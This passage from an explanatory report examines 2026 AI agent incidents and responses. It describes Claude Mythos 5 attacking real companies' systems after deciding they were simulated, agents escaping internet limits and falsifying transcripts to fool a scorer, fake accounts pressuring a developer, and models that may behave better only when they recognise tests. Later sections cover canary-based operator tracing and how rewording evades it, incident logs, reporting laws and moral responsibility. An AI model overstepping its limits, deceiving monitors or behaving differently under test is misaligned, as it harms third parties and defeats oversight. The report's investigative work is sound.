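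Anthropic has studied the early version of Opus 4.6 less closely. That model never called its surroundings simulated, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. It raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%, and it never asked whether it had permission. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident, largely because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task.

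### Misconfiguration or misalignment

The misconfiguration and the models' behavior were both "but for" causes of the incidents, since a sealed environment would have prevented all of them and a more cautious model would have stopped. Accepting one explanation therefore does not rule out the other. The open connection explains why these exercises harmed real companies when thousands of similar ones did not, but not why Mythos 5 continued where another model would have stopped.

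Anthropic tested the second point by giving different models Mythos 5's transcript up to the moment it committed to its plan. Mythos 5 declined to proceed on the next turn in about 23% of reruns. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined every time, and most of the other models declined in 53% to 85% of reruns. Because all of them read the same false prompt and the same evidence, this is good evidence that the model made a difference, although a single turn after another model's work is a limited test. The ranking also changed with the transcript. Opus 5 almost never declined when given the internal research model's transcript.

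A separate incident supports the same conclusion. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. Anthropic confirms that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain that case. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Most commercial agents also need access to the outside world, so isolation alone cannot solve the problem.

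Anthropic did not find a single root cause in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying its surroundings were simulated. It was right that they were simulated, because those tasks used mock websites. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. That would explain the false conclusion, but not why the model treated a simulation as permission to do harm.

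One of Anthropic's decisions probably contributed too. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the training for one included tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy of the model trained on a broader set of such tasks had an average score for biased reasoning of about 2.8 instead of 4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

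Newer models seem to behave better, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way, and this time it was. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about whether its successors improved through training or because they recognise tests. If they recognise tests, a lower rate in a simulation is weak evidence of how they would treat a real company.

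Nearly all the evidence about what the models believed comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the answer, though it published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse. METR agreed in September to investigate all four incidents independently, but its *Updates* page listed no report on them in late November 2026. The page also omits METR's August report on the OpenAI incident, so a report on the four may still exist, though there was no sign of one elsewhere. A long wait would be normal, since METR thinks a full investigation, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

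### What "knew" can mean

Whether Mythos 5 committed a knowing violation depends partly on what it means for a model to know something. In people, the signs of knowledge usually appear together. Someone who knows that a gun is loaded will generally say so if asked, recognise the bullets, and handle the gun differently. Mythos 5 showed some signs of knowledge but not others.

| Possible meaning of "the model knew the internet was real" | How to test it | Result for Mythos 5 |
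|---|---|---|
| It stated this in its reasoning | Read the reasoning | Clearly in three cases, at least one of which it soon took back |
| It was able to recognise it | Show fresh copies the evidence | Yes, for 79% of the outputs |
| Evidence of it changed what the model did | Edit the evidence and rerun | Only when the statement was unambiguous |
| Its internal activity represented it | Interpretability tools | Weak and inconclusive signs |

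Being able to recognise a fact is not enough to make a violation knowing. A distracted driver may miss a red light that he was able to see. Requiring a clear statement of the fact in the model's reasoning is too strict, because a model could then avoid the charge by never writing the fact down. The essay defines a model's motives as simple factors that help explain its behaviour across many situations, and one can define its beliefs in much the same way. By that definition, Mythos 5 did not firmly believe that the internet was real, since a plain statement that it was real changed the model's behaviour. But it did not firmly believe in the simulation either. If it had, strong evidence against the simulation should have affected its behaviour more.

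There may be no single answer to whether a model knew it was breaking a rule. The essay warns that a model can be "split-brained": a thought may be present at one point in its text and absent at the next, or one internal mechanism may drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. Asking the model does not settle the question, even when its answers are informative. In *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers or insecure code, which made their outputs more harmful in general, and then reversed the change with further training. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness closely followed the changes in their behaviour. The researchers could not tell whether the models had detected something about themselves or had only acquired a new self-description along with the new behaviour.

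On the evidence so far, "recklessness" describes Mythos 5's conduct better than "mistake" or "knowing violation". It had ample reason to suspect that it was attacking real systems, sometimes acknowledged the possibility, and continued without checking. Engineers can choose remedies without settling what it knew, because the edited reruns show which changes affect a model's behavior. Opus 4.7 mainly needed a clear statement of what it was allowed to attack. More realistic-looking evidence would not have stopped Mythos 5, because it sometimes wrote that its target might be real and attacked it anyway.

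## Tracing the operator and examining the records

Anthropic and OpenAI could study what their agents had done because they held the traces. The organisations under attack had only their own server logs. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in July 2026, it had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

Hugging Face detected its attacker but could not identify it. According to The Decoder, forensic analysis by Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

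### Finding the account behind an agent

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's operator is hard to trace because the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor that hosts the agent's model. The victim sees what the agent does but not whose it is. The vendor sees the text going in and out of the model and the account that pays for it, but not what the agent does elsewhere. The researchers propose planting a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read, and then searching vendors' logs for it.

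Suppose a purchasing agent gets stuck in a loop and sends a small supplier thousands of price enquiries without naming the company behind it. Tracing it would take four steps:

1. **Plant the signal.** An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, adds an invented reference code like RMA-7T4Q19 to the supplier's reply. The harness passes the reply to the model, so the code enters the vendor's log.
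2. **Ask the vendors.** The body notes when the agent read the reply and asks each vendor to search the minutes around that time.
3. **Search the logs.** Each vendor checks every session that was active in that window.
4. **Act on a match.** The vendor can warn the account holder, suspend the account, or hand over the details under legal process.

If nobody can contact the agent directly, the body has to guess where it will go next and plant the signal there. A wrong guess produces no match, so it wastes effort without incriminating anyone.

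In tests, the search found every code planted in a conversation or a hacking exercise, provided it reached the model. Ordinary harnesses sometimes strip or summarise a page before the model sees it, and visible text and file names survived this better than hidden page data.

An operator who wants to stay hidden can have another program reword everything the agent reads, which destroys exact codes. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues plant traits instead, such as an angry tone or a particular page layout. Each trait is common, so the authorised body secretly picks several from a long list, and the vendor uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of them. The table gives results with five planted traits. In the targeted attack, the operator knows the whole list but not which traits are in use.

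| Test | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewording | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewording defeated the method in most conversations. In a separate test with nine traits, the search still found 85% of them, and the rewording doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers. An operator can also discard every session that looks marked, but at the stricter settings tested, this also discarded 43–84% of unmarked sessions. That would probably ruin a scam that depends on long conversations, but it matters less to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

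False matches are a problem for the same reason as a monitor's false alarms, because nearly every session searched is innocent. If 20,000 conversations are active in the search window, a 1.5% error rate produces 300 innocent matches alongside the right one. With nine traits and a stricter threshold the rate fell to 0.2%, or 40 innocent matches, but the search then found only 79% of marked conversations. Repeating the whole procedure with new traits would help more. If the errors were independent and the same 20,000 sessions were active, only four or five innocent ones would match both times, and the right one would do so 93% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a long, varied conversation will tend to match whatever the traits are. (Length may also have flattered the web and hacking results, because the marked examples there were longer than the unmarked ones.)

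A vendor can use trait matching to list accounts for review, but should not suspend an account on that basis alone. An exact code is much stronger evidence.

### What tracing assumes, and the alternatives

The method works only if a vendor hosts the model, keeps logs and searches them honestly. It cannot trace an operator who runs a model on private machines. It also cannot trace some customers of the large vendors, because OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the vendors store no data by default. A search that covered only customers' accounts would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own tests.

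Planting a signal also takes time, which a victim doesn't have if the agent does its damage in one request. However, Chocron and colleagues count any long, unique piece of text that the agent has read as a possible canary. So a victim could, in principle, give the vendor an unusual file name from the attacked server after the attack, if the vendor still had the logs.

Most of the people who lose privacy in the search have nothing to do with the incident. The vendor runs the search itself, so the authorised body never sees unrelated sessions, but the vendor has to keep logs tied to accounts and scan the sessions of everyone who was active at the time. A false match exposes an innocent customer to review. The procedure could also identify someone with a good reason for anonymity, such as a journalist using an agent to collect documents from a hostile company's website. Chocron and colleagues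 want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests each party can make, and keep a record for audit. These safeguards depend on a sound process for deciding who is authorised.

An agent identifier works much like a licence plate. It is a label that gives the operator's name or a number that a registry can link to the operator. Labels are easy to copy, so the operator can instead sign each request with a secret cryptographic key. The website checks the signature against the matching public key, which shows that the request came from someone holding the secret key. The check takes a fraction of a second, and a false match is practically impossible.

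Identifiers would work better than tracing for the stuck purchasing agent, whose owner has nothing to hide and would like to know about the fault. They would have done little for Hugging Face, because agents that had broken out of their test environment had no reason to attach OpenAI's signature. An attacker who steals a key can also sign as somebody else. Websites could refuse unsigned requests, but that would also shut out people and software with no key. Identifiers also raise a privacy problem of their own, because they reveal something about the operator to every site the agent visits, whereas tracing begins only after a complaint. The two approaches suit different operators, so a sensible system would probably use both.

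Tracing an agent's operator leads to an account or a key. Its holder may be a deployer whose customer gave the agent its task, or someone whose password was stolen. Investigators need the records to find out what went wrong.

### The records an investigation needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to connect possible causes with the evidence for each. They sort causes into three groups:

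- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the harness.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular run, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with false or malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use these as labels for observable behaviour and do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

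The evidence comes from activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Investigators can identify system factors from standing instructions, harness logs and records of changes to the system, and contextual factors from the user's request, the outside text the model received and the state of each tool. Cognitive errors are harder to establish, and the evidence for them is mainly the model's written reasoning and its actions.

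In the order for 400 cases, several of these causes would have produced exactly the same purchase:

| Possible cause | Type | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The ordering system had no limit on quantity | System | The harness's settings and change log |
| The harness removed the word "case" before the model saw the page | System | The original page beside the text the model received |
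| The supplier had switched from units to cases | Contextual | A saved copy of the order page, or the supplier's own change history |
| The agent overlooked the word "case" | Cognitive (observation) | The text the model received and its reasoning |
| The agent read "case" as a single packaged item | Cognitive (understanding) | Its reasoning |
| The agent suspected a problem but did not check | Cognitive (decision) | Its reasoning |
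| The agent worked out 34 but entered 400 | Cognitive (execution) | Its reasoning beside the tool request |

A log of only the agent's actions would show that it entered 400, but would not be enough to tell the last five rows apart. The retailer may be unable to recover the missing information later, because the supplier's page may have changed again.

No single party is likely to hold everything on the list. The model's developer knows about training, the retailer has the harness settings, and the supplier has the page's history. Public accounts of incidents also tend to omit the details needed to establish the cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. Published advisories describe the attack but not whether the model failed to recognise the instructions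 as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. The two failures need different fixes, and an outsider cannot check whether Microsoft's patch addressed the right one.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs, and that developers and deployers keep the complete logs for investigators. Under this proposal, developers and deployers would keep logs for a limited period by default, and for longer where agents handle money or use people's accounts. In 2025 Anthropic's default was 30 days. If the retailer found surplus stock only during a stocktake every 90 days, and bad orders were equally likely on any day, two thirds of the relevant logs would already be gone. But keeping logs for longer means storing more private information, because they may contain a user's emails, purchases and location.

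Investigators also need to know that the records are genuine. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. They developed a technique for running one command while appearing to run another. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In October 2026, it argued that the tools for observing agents should count as "security-critical infrastructure". Records that the agent cannot access are a useful check. For example, if the purchasing agent's log and the supplier's order record disagree, the investigator at least knows that one of them is wrong.

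### Who may examine them

The company whose agent caused the harm owns most of these records and has an interest in what they show. METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (28 July 2026) proposes that outside researchers lead the investigation of serious cases, or at least review it in depth.

According to The Decoder, the proposal has two groups of questions. The first concerns the agents' behaviour: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second concerns causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR's inquiry at OpenAI began the next day, with much less access than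 the proposal recommends.

| | METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the internal research model that most of the attacking agents used |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly all from 7–13 July |
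| Staff | Interviews | OpenAI staff answered questions and gathered data |
| Training | Search training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retrain without parts of it | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, over three visits |

The inquiry also did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI set the inquiry's seven questions. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR and Redwood Research state that, apart from the cases they point out, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions.

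The investigators had six days to examine the transcripts, which were extremely long. Three people reading for ten hours a day, at an hour per transcript, would have needed 43 days. The investigators therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Many of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One agent's summary did not make clear that the action it described was malicious and deceptive.

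METR nevertheless considers the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought in outside researchers while its own investigation was still running, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them, and invited them back twice when they reported gaps in the data. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

Critics replied that a report on these terms could not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates and the questions, could remove text, and could decline to invite anyone next time. One critic wanted investigators to have the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes whether or not the airline agrees. METR acknowledges in its report that its researchers knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from admitting outsiders again, and that this affected judgement calls during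 drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Both sides have a good case, because they are judging different things. The researchers seem to have done their own analysis, and they reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about the agents' main motive. But they could analyse only what OpenAI let them see, so the report is good evidence about one week in July and very little about how the behaviour arose in training.

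Anthropic agreed to wider terms in September. It will give METR transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and has permitted employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary.

Giving outside reviewers access is of limited use to the public if the company controls what they publish. Anthropic had the right to veto an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any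 finding depended on the missing material. This is an improvement because readers can at least learn when something important is missing.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further by proposing permanent outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, and that the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's records support this, since they show that agents were already leaving each other notes during training in May. However, evaluators who work inside a company for years may become less willing to criticise it, so they would also need strong publication rights.

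### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

The inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. So far, the law requires companies to keep some records and report some incidents, but most of these duties apply to narrow classes of systems.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. "High-risk" covers listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, Article 12 does not specify what each entry must contain, so a log could comply without preserving the model's reasoning or the full text it read.

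Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority. The provider normally has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A similar rule for test environments would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents were using and erased their messages.

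The EU postponed the high-risk rules when it amended the Act in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until those rules apply. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice for these developers gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

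California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and its amended text largely follows California's definitions. Neither law requires a business that only uses an agent to report incidents.

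### Which deviations count

Under the EU Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
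- death or injury from loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If nobody has been hurt and the damage is no more than $1 billion, only the last of these can apply. The table applies the definitions to cases from earlier sections, as if all the rules were already in force and covered the companies involved. These are interpretations, since no authority has ruled on any of the cases.

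| Deviation | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order for 400 cases | No, not a high-risk use | No | No |
| A hiring tool that marks down women's résumés | Yes, if it breaks equality law | Unlikely | No |
| Deletion of PocketOS's database | Probably not a high-risk use | Arguable, as serious harm to property | No |
| Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | No | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | Probably not |
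| The attack on Hugging Face | No | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | Arguable |

The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case to classify under California's definition. The agents got around limits on their internet access and falsified parts of their transcripts, and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. However, the falsified passages were small and the agents meant them for an automatic scorer. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Mythos 5 case is easier to classify because nobody was injured and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. An agent's break-ins at several companies can therefore fall outside the state definitions.

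The deadlines also depend on when an incident is detected. OpenAI traced the attack on 19–20 July. If the deadlines had run from the 20th, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report under New York's rule and until 4 August under California's, both well after the attack had ended. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August, so even under a 72-hour limit, no report would have been due for about seven months.

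These reports go to public authorities, and none of the provisions described here requires the developer to tell the victim. A company that never noticed the intrusion may therefore learn of it only if another law, such as one on data breaches, requires notice or the developer chooses to contact it.

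## Moral responsibility for outcomes nobody foresaw

Good records may show how an agent caused harm without settling who deserves blame for it. The retailer could know that the supplier had switched to selling by the case, that the agent typed 400 and that no rule limited the quantity, and still find that everyone involved had acted in good faith. Some philosophers argue that nobody can be held responsible for harms like this, but whether that is true depends partly on what "responsible" means.

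### What "responsible" can mean

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of "responsibility", adapting a list by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Causal responsibility means being one of the causes of an outcome. Role-responsibility means having tasks or duties that come with a position, such as a safety engineer's duty to test. Legal liability has its own rules. Moral responsibility has two levels. At the first, an outcome is attributable to someone who caused it, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. At the second, that person also deserves blame because they fell short of a moral duty or of the care people expect of each other.

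Someone may owe an explanation without deserving blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver called it bad luck and left, most people would be appalled. Kiener concludes that the driver is answerable to the parents, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. The driver's answer may be simply that he did his best and failed.

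Kiener also draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. A duty to repair harm can arise in the same way, though it is harder to justify making a blameless person repair all of it.

| Sense | What it requires | The lorry driver |
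|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being one of the causes | Yes |
| Blame | Causing the harm, with enough control and foresight, and falling short of a duty or standard of care | No |
| Answerability | Causing the harm and having had a duty to guard against it | Yes, according to Kiener |
| Duty to repair | Having failed to prevent a harm one had reason to prevent | At least an acknowledgement |

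Many philosophers reject Kiener's view of the driver because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive. Kiener's view seems right at least until people know whether the driver was at fault, since asking the driver is one of the main ways to find out.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. The user is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes and the manufacturer for one that does not, so each is responsible for what they can control. For example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

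Machines that learn while in use upset this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Nobody in the building had told it to do so either. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

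1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge of the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning system's particular action, or enough knowledge of it in advance.
3. The system itself cannot bear responsibility.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm that the action causes.

Most current agents do not learn in quite this sense, because their underlying model stays the same from one order to the next. This does not defeat the argument, which requires only that their behavior be unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that opaque software and large numbers of contributors can cause the same problem without any learning.

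Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has made no targeting error and has its own reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each:

- **The programmers** may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. And if it is truly autonomous, it can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
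- **The commanding officer** is a more natural choice, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But a shell doesn't choose its target. The more a weapon does so, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.
- **The aircraft** could be responsible only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks that punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

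Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for the weapons that existed in 2007, so the argument is about much more autonomous ones.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

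*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that people can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon doesn't know whether, when or where it will kill civilians, but knows, or should know, that it might.

Suppose a retailer runs 50 purchasing agents, each placing one order a week, and each order has a one in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong. In a year the agents place 2,600 orders, and the chance of at least one bad order is about 93%. The retailer can't predict which order will be bad, but it has good reason to prepare for one.

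Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it. A statistic such as "97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance" does not guarantee that a given lift will work, so Matthias thinks it does not help decide who is responsible. But responsibility does not require certainty about a particular case. People blame drunk drivers who did not know whom they would hit, because knowing the risk was enough to oblige them not to drive.

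A better objection is that almost any harm is foreseeable if the description is vague enough. Everyone knows that "something may go wrong" with any machine, and if that were enough, nobody could ever plead ignorance. The description therefore has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The agent may order the wrong quantity" is specific enough because it suggests a limit on quantity or a review of unusually expensive orders. Someone could take either precaution without foreseeing that a supplier would switch to cases of twelve.

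The test also helps with a harder example from *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021), in which a care home's lifting robot adapts to its users' preferences. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders. Porter presents this as a harm that people arguably failed to foresee without being negligent. That is plausible for the lawnmower's effect, but excessive force is one of the first dangers anyone would consider in a robot that lifts elderly people, and a mechanical limit on force would work whatever the cause.

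By this standard, OpenAI could have foreseen at least the kind of attack that hit Hugging Face in July 2026, because its responders had traced unauthorised network scanning to the same test in June. OpenAI had less reason to foresee such behaviour before May, when it found the first improvised message board.

Some harms will still be of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a responsibility gap may remain in those cases. The reply therefore shrinks the gap, probably by a lot, but doesn't close it.

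### Control over earlier decisions

The retailer had no control over the agent at the moment it typed 400, but the retailer did control whether to use an agent, what the agent could do without approval, and whether to limit the size of an order. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares such decisions to that of a person with epilepsy who chooses to drive, knowing that a seizure is possible. The driver has a seizure at the wheel, cannot control the car, and injures a cyclist.

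How much blame the driver deserves depends on the risk. A driver who has been free of seizures for years and has a doctor's approval deserves much less than one who had a seizure last week. Likewise, a deployer who has tested an agent thoroughly deserves much less blame than one who has not. The chapter counts both drivers as responsible, but only in the sense that they are proper candidates for punishment, which is a weaker claim than saying they deserve it.

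Porter develops the same idea as a theory of delegation. Responsibility traces back to the people who delegated the task, including those who put the system to work and those who designed and approved it for that purpose. They deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose did not justify the risk to others. The second condition matters because a company can take every normal precaution with a system it had no good reason to build.

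Medsker and Virmani (2026) apply this reasoning to current agents in *The accountability vacuum*. When an agent deletes a live database, people have already set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Medsker and Virmani object to the word "autonomous" because engineers use it for software that runs without step-by-step instructions, while moral philosophers use it for the ability to act on principles one has accepted. A company that blames an accident on its agent's "autonomous behaviour" exploits this ambiguity to distract from its own decisions.

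Matthias would reply that this changes the subject. A manufacturer may be responsible for selling a dangerous lift without a warning, but Matthias says this is different from being responsible for what the lift did. His distinction has some merit. Suppose two retailers both omit a quantity limit, but only one deals with a supplier that has switched to selling by the case. Their decisions were equally careless, so it is hard to see why one deserves more blame, but only the retailer with that supplier has anything to explain or repair. The earlier decision can justify the blame even if the result determines what the retailer owes afterwards.

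This division also answers part of Sparrow's worry about the officer. It would be unfair to punish an officer as if they had personally chosen to bomb the soldiers, but fair to blame them for sending an unpredictable weapon to a place where soldiers were likely to surrender. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes this point with the example of child soldiers. Sparrow uses the same example to argue that nobody is responsible for the deaths, because commanders do not control the children they send to fight, but most people would surely blame the commander.

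### Blaming the agent

Hardly anyone thinks current AI systems can be held morally responsible, but the reasons vary. Sparrow argues that a machine cannot suffer punishment. Porter and colleagues say AI systems are not voluntary actors, because they cannot choose to act otherwise. In the earlier thesis, Porter allowed that future systems might bear a small share of responsibility if they came to act out of real concern for others.

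It is still reasonable to call Claude Mythos 5's conduct reckless. The word describes a pattern in the model's behavior, which helps engineers identify what to change. It doesn't imply that the model deserves punishment, or that Anthropic deserves any less blame for how it trained and tested the model.

### Sharing responsibility and accepting it in advance

Even if no single person had full control, several people together may have had enough. Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Developers, testers, regulators, managers and users all have duties to guard against certain harms, so when a system causes one of those harms, everyone who contributed to it is answerable. This kind of responsibility doesn't shrink for each person as more people become involved. One of 700 people may bear 1/700 of the causal responsibility, but a manager who ignored a warning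 isn't excused because 699 others ignored it too.

Kiener accepts that when many people are responsible, it is impractical to demand answers from all of them and arbitrary to pick out a few. One solution is for someone to volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connects that person to its actions.

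The obvious objection is that people cannot become responsible just by saying they are. If a stranger offered to take the blame for the lorry driver's accident, nobody would think the stranger had done anything wrong. Kiener replies that the people involved with an AI system are already answerable, so volunteering only makes it fair to approach the volunteer first. That reply works for explanations and repairs, which people can promise, but not for blame. Accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a system does also means much more from someone with the power to refuse deployment, since anyone without that power is a scapegoat chosen in advance.

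A defender of the responsibility gap can object that the gap is an absence of blame, and Kiener has found only answerability. Kiener asks why anyone would still need blame if there were a fair system for demanding answers. One possible reason, from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, is that people who can expect to escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. Kiener can partly accommodate this, because asking for explanations sometimes reveals a fault, and blame is then appropriate. If it reveals no fault, the prospect of blame probably wouldn't have made anyone more careful.

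### One gap, several gaps or none

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. On this view, moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people already adjust to unusual cases and can extend to new technology. This usefully corrects Matthias, who treats the conditions for responsibility as fixed. But people may adapt the practice slowly or badly, and in the meantime victims may have nobody to hold responsible.

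In 2016, Simpson and Müller accepted that nobody may be to blame for some accidents but denied that this is new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument takes for granted what counts as reasonable care, which is still in dispute for AI although engineers broadly agree on it for bridges. They also object to letting technical experts alone decide how much safety is enough.

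Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that "the" responsibility gap is really at least four problems:

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame for a harm, because everyone has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own decisions to each other, like a doctor who relies on a diagnosis that the software cannot justify.
- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for example because a private contractor built its software and will not reveal how it works.
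- **Active responsibility.** The people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

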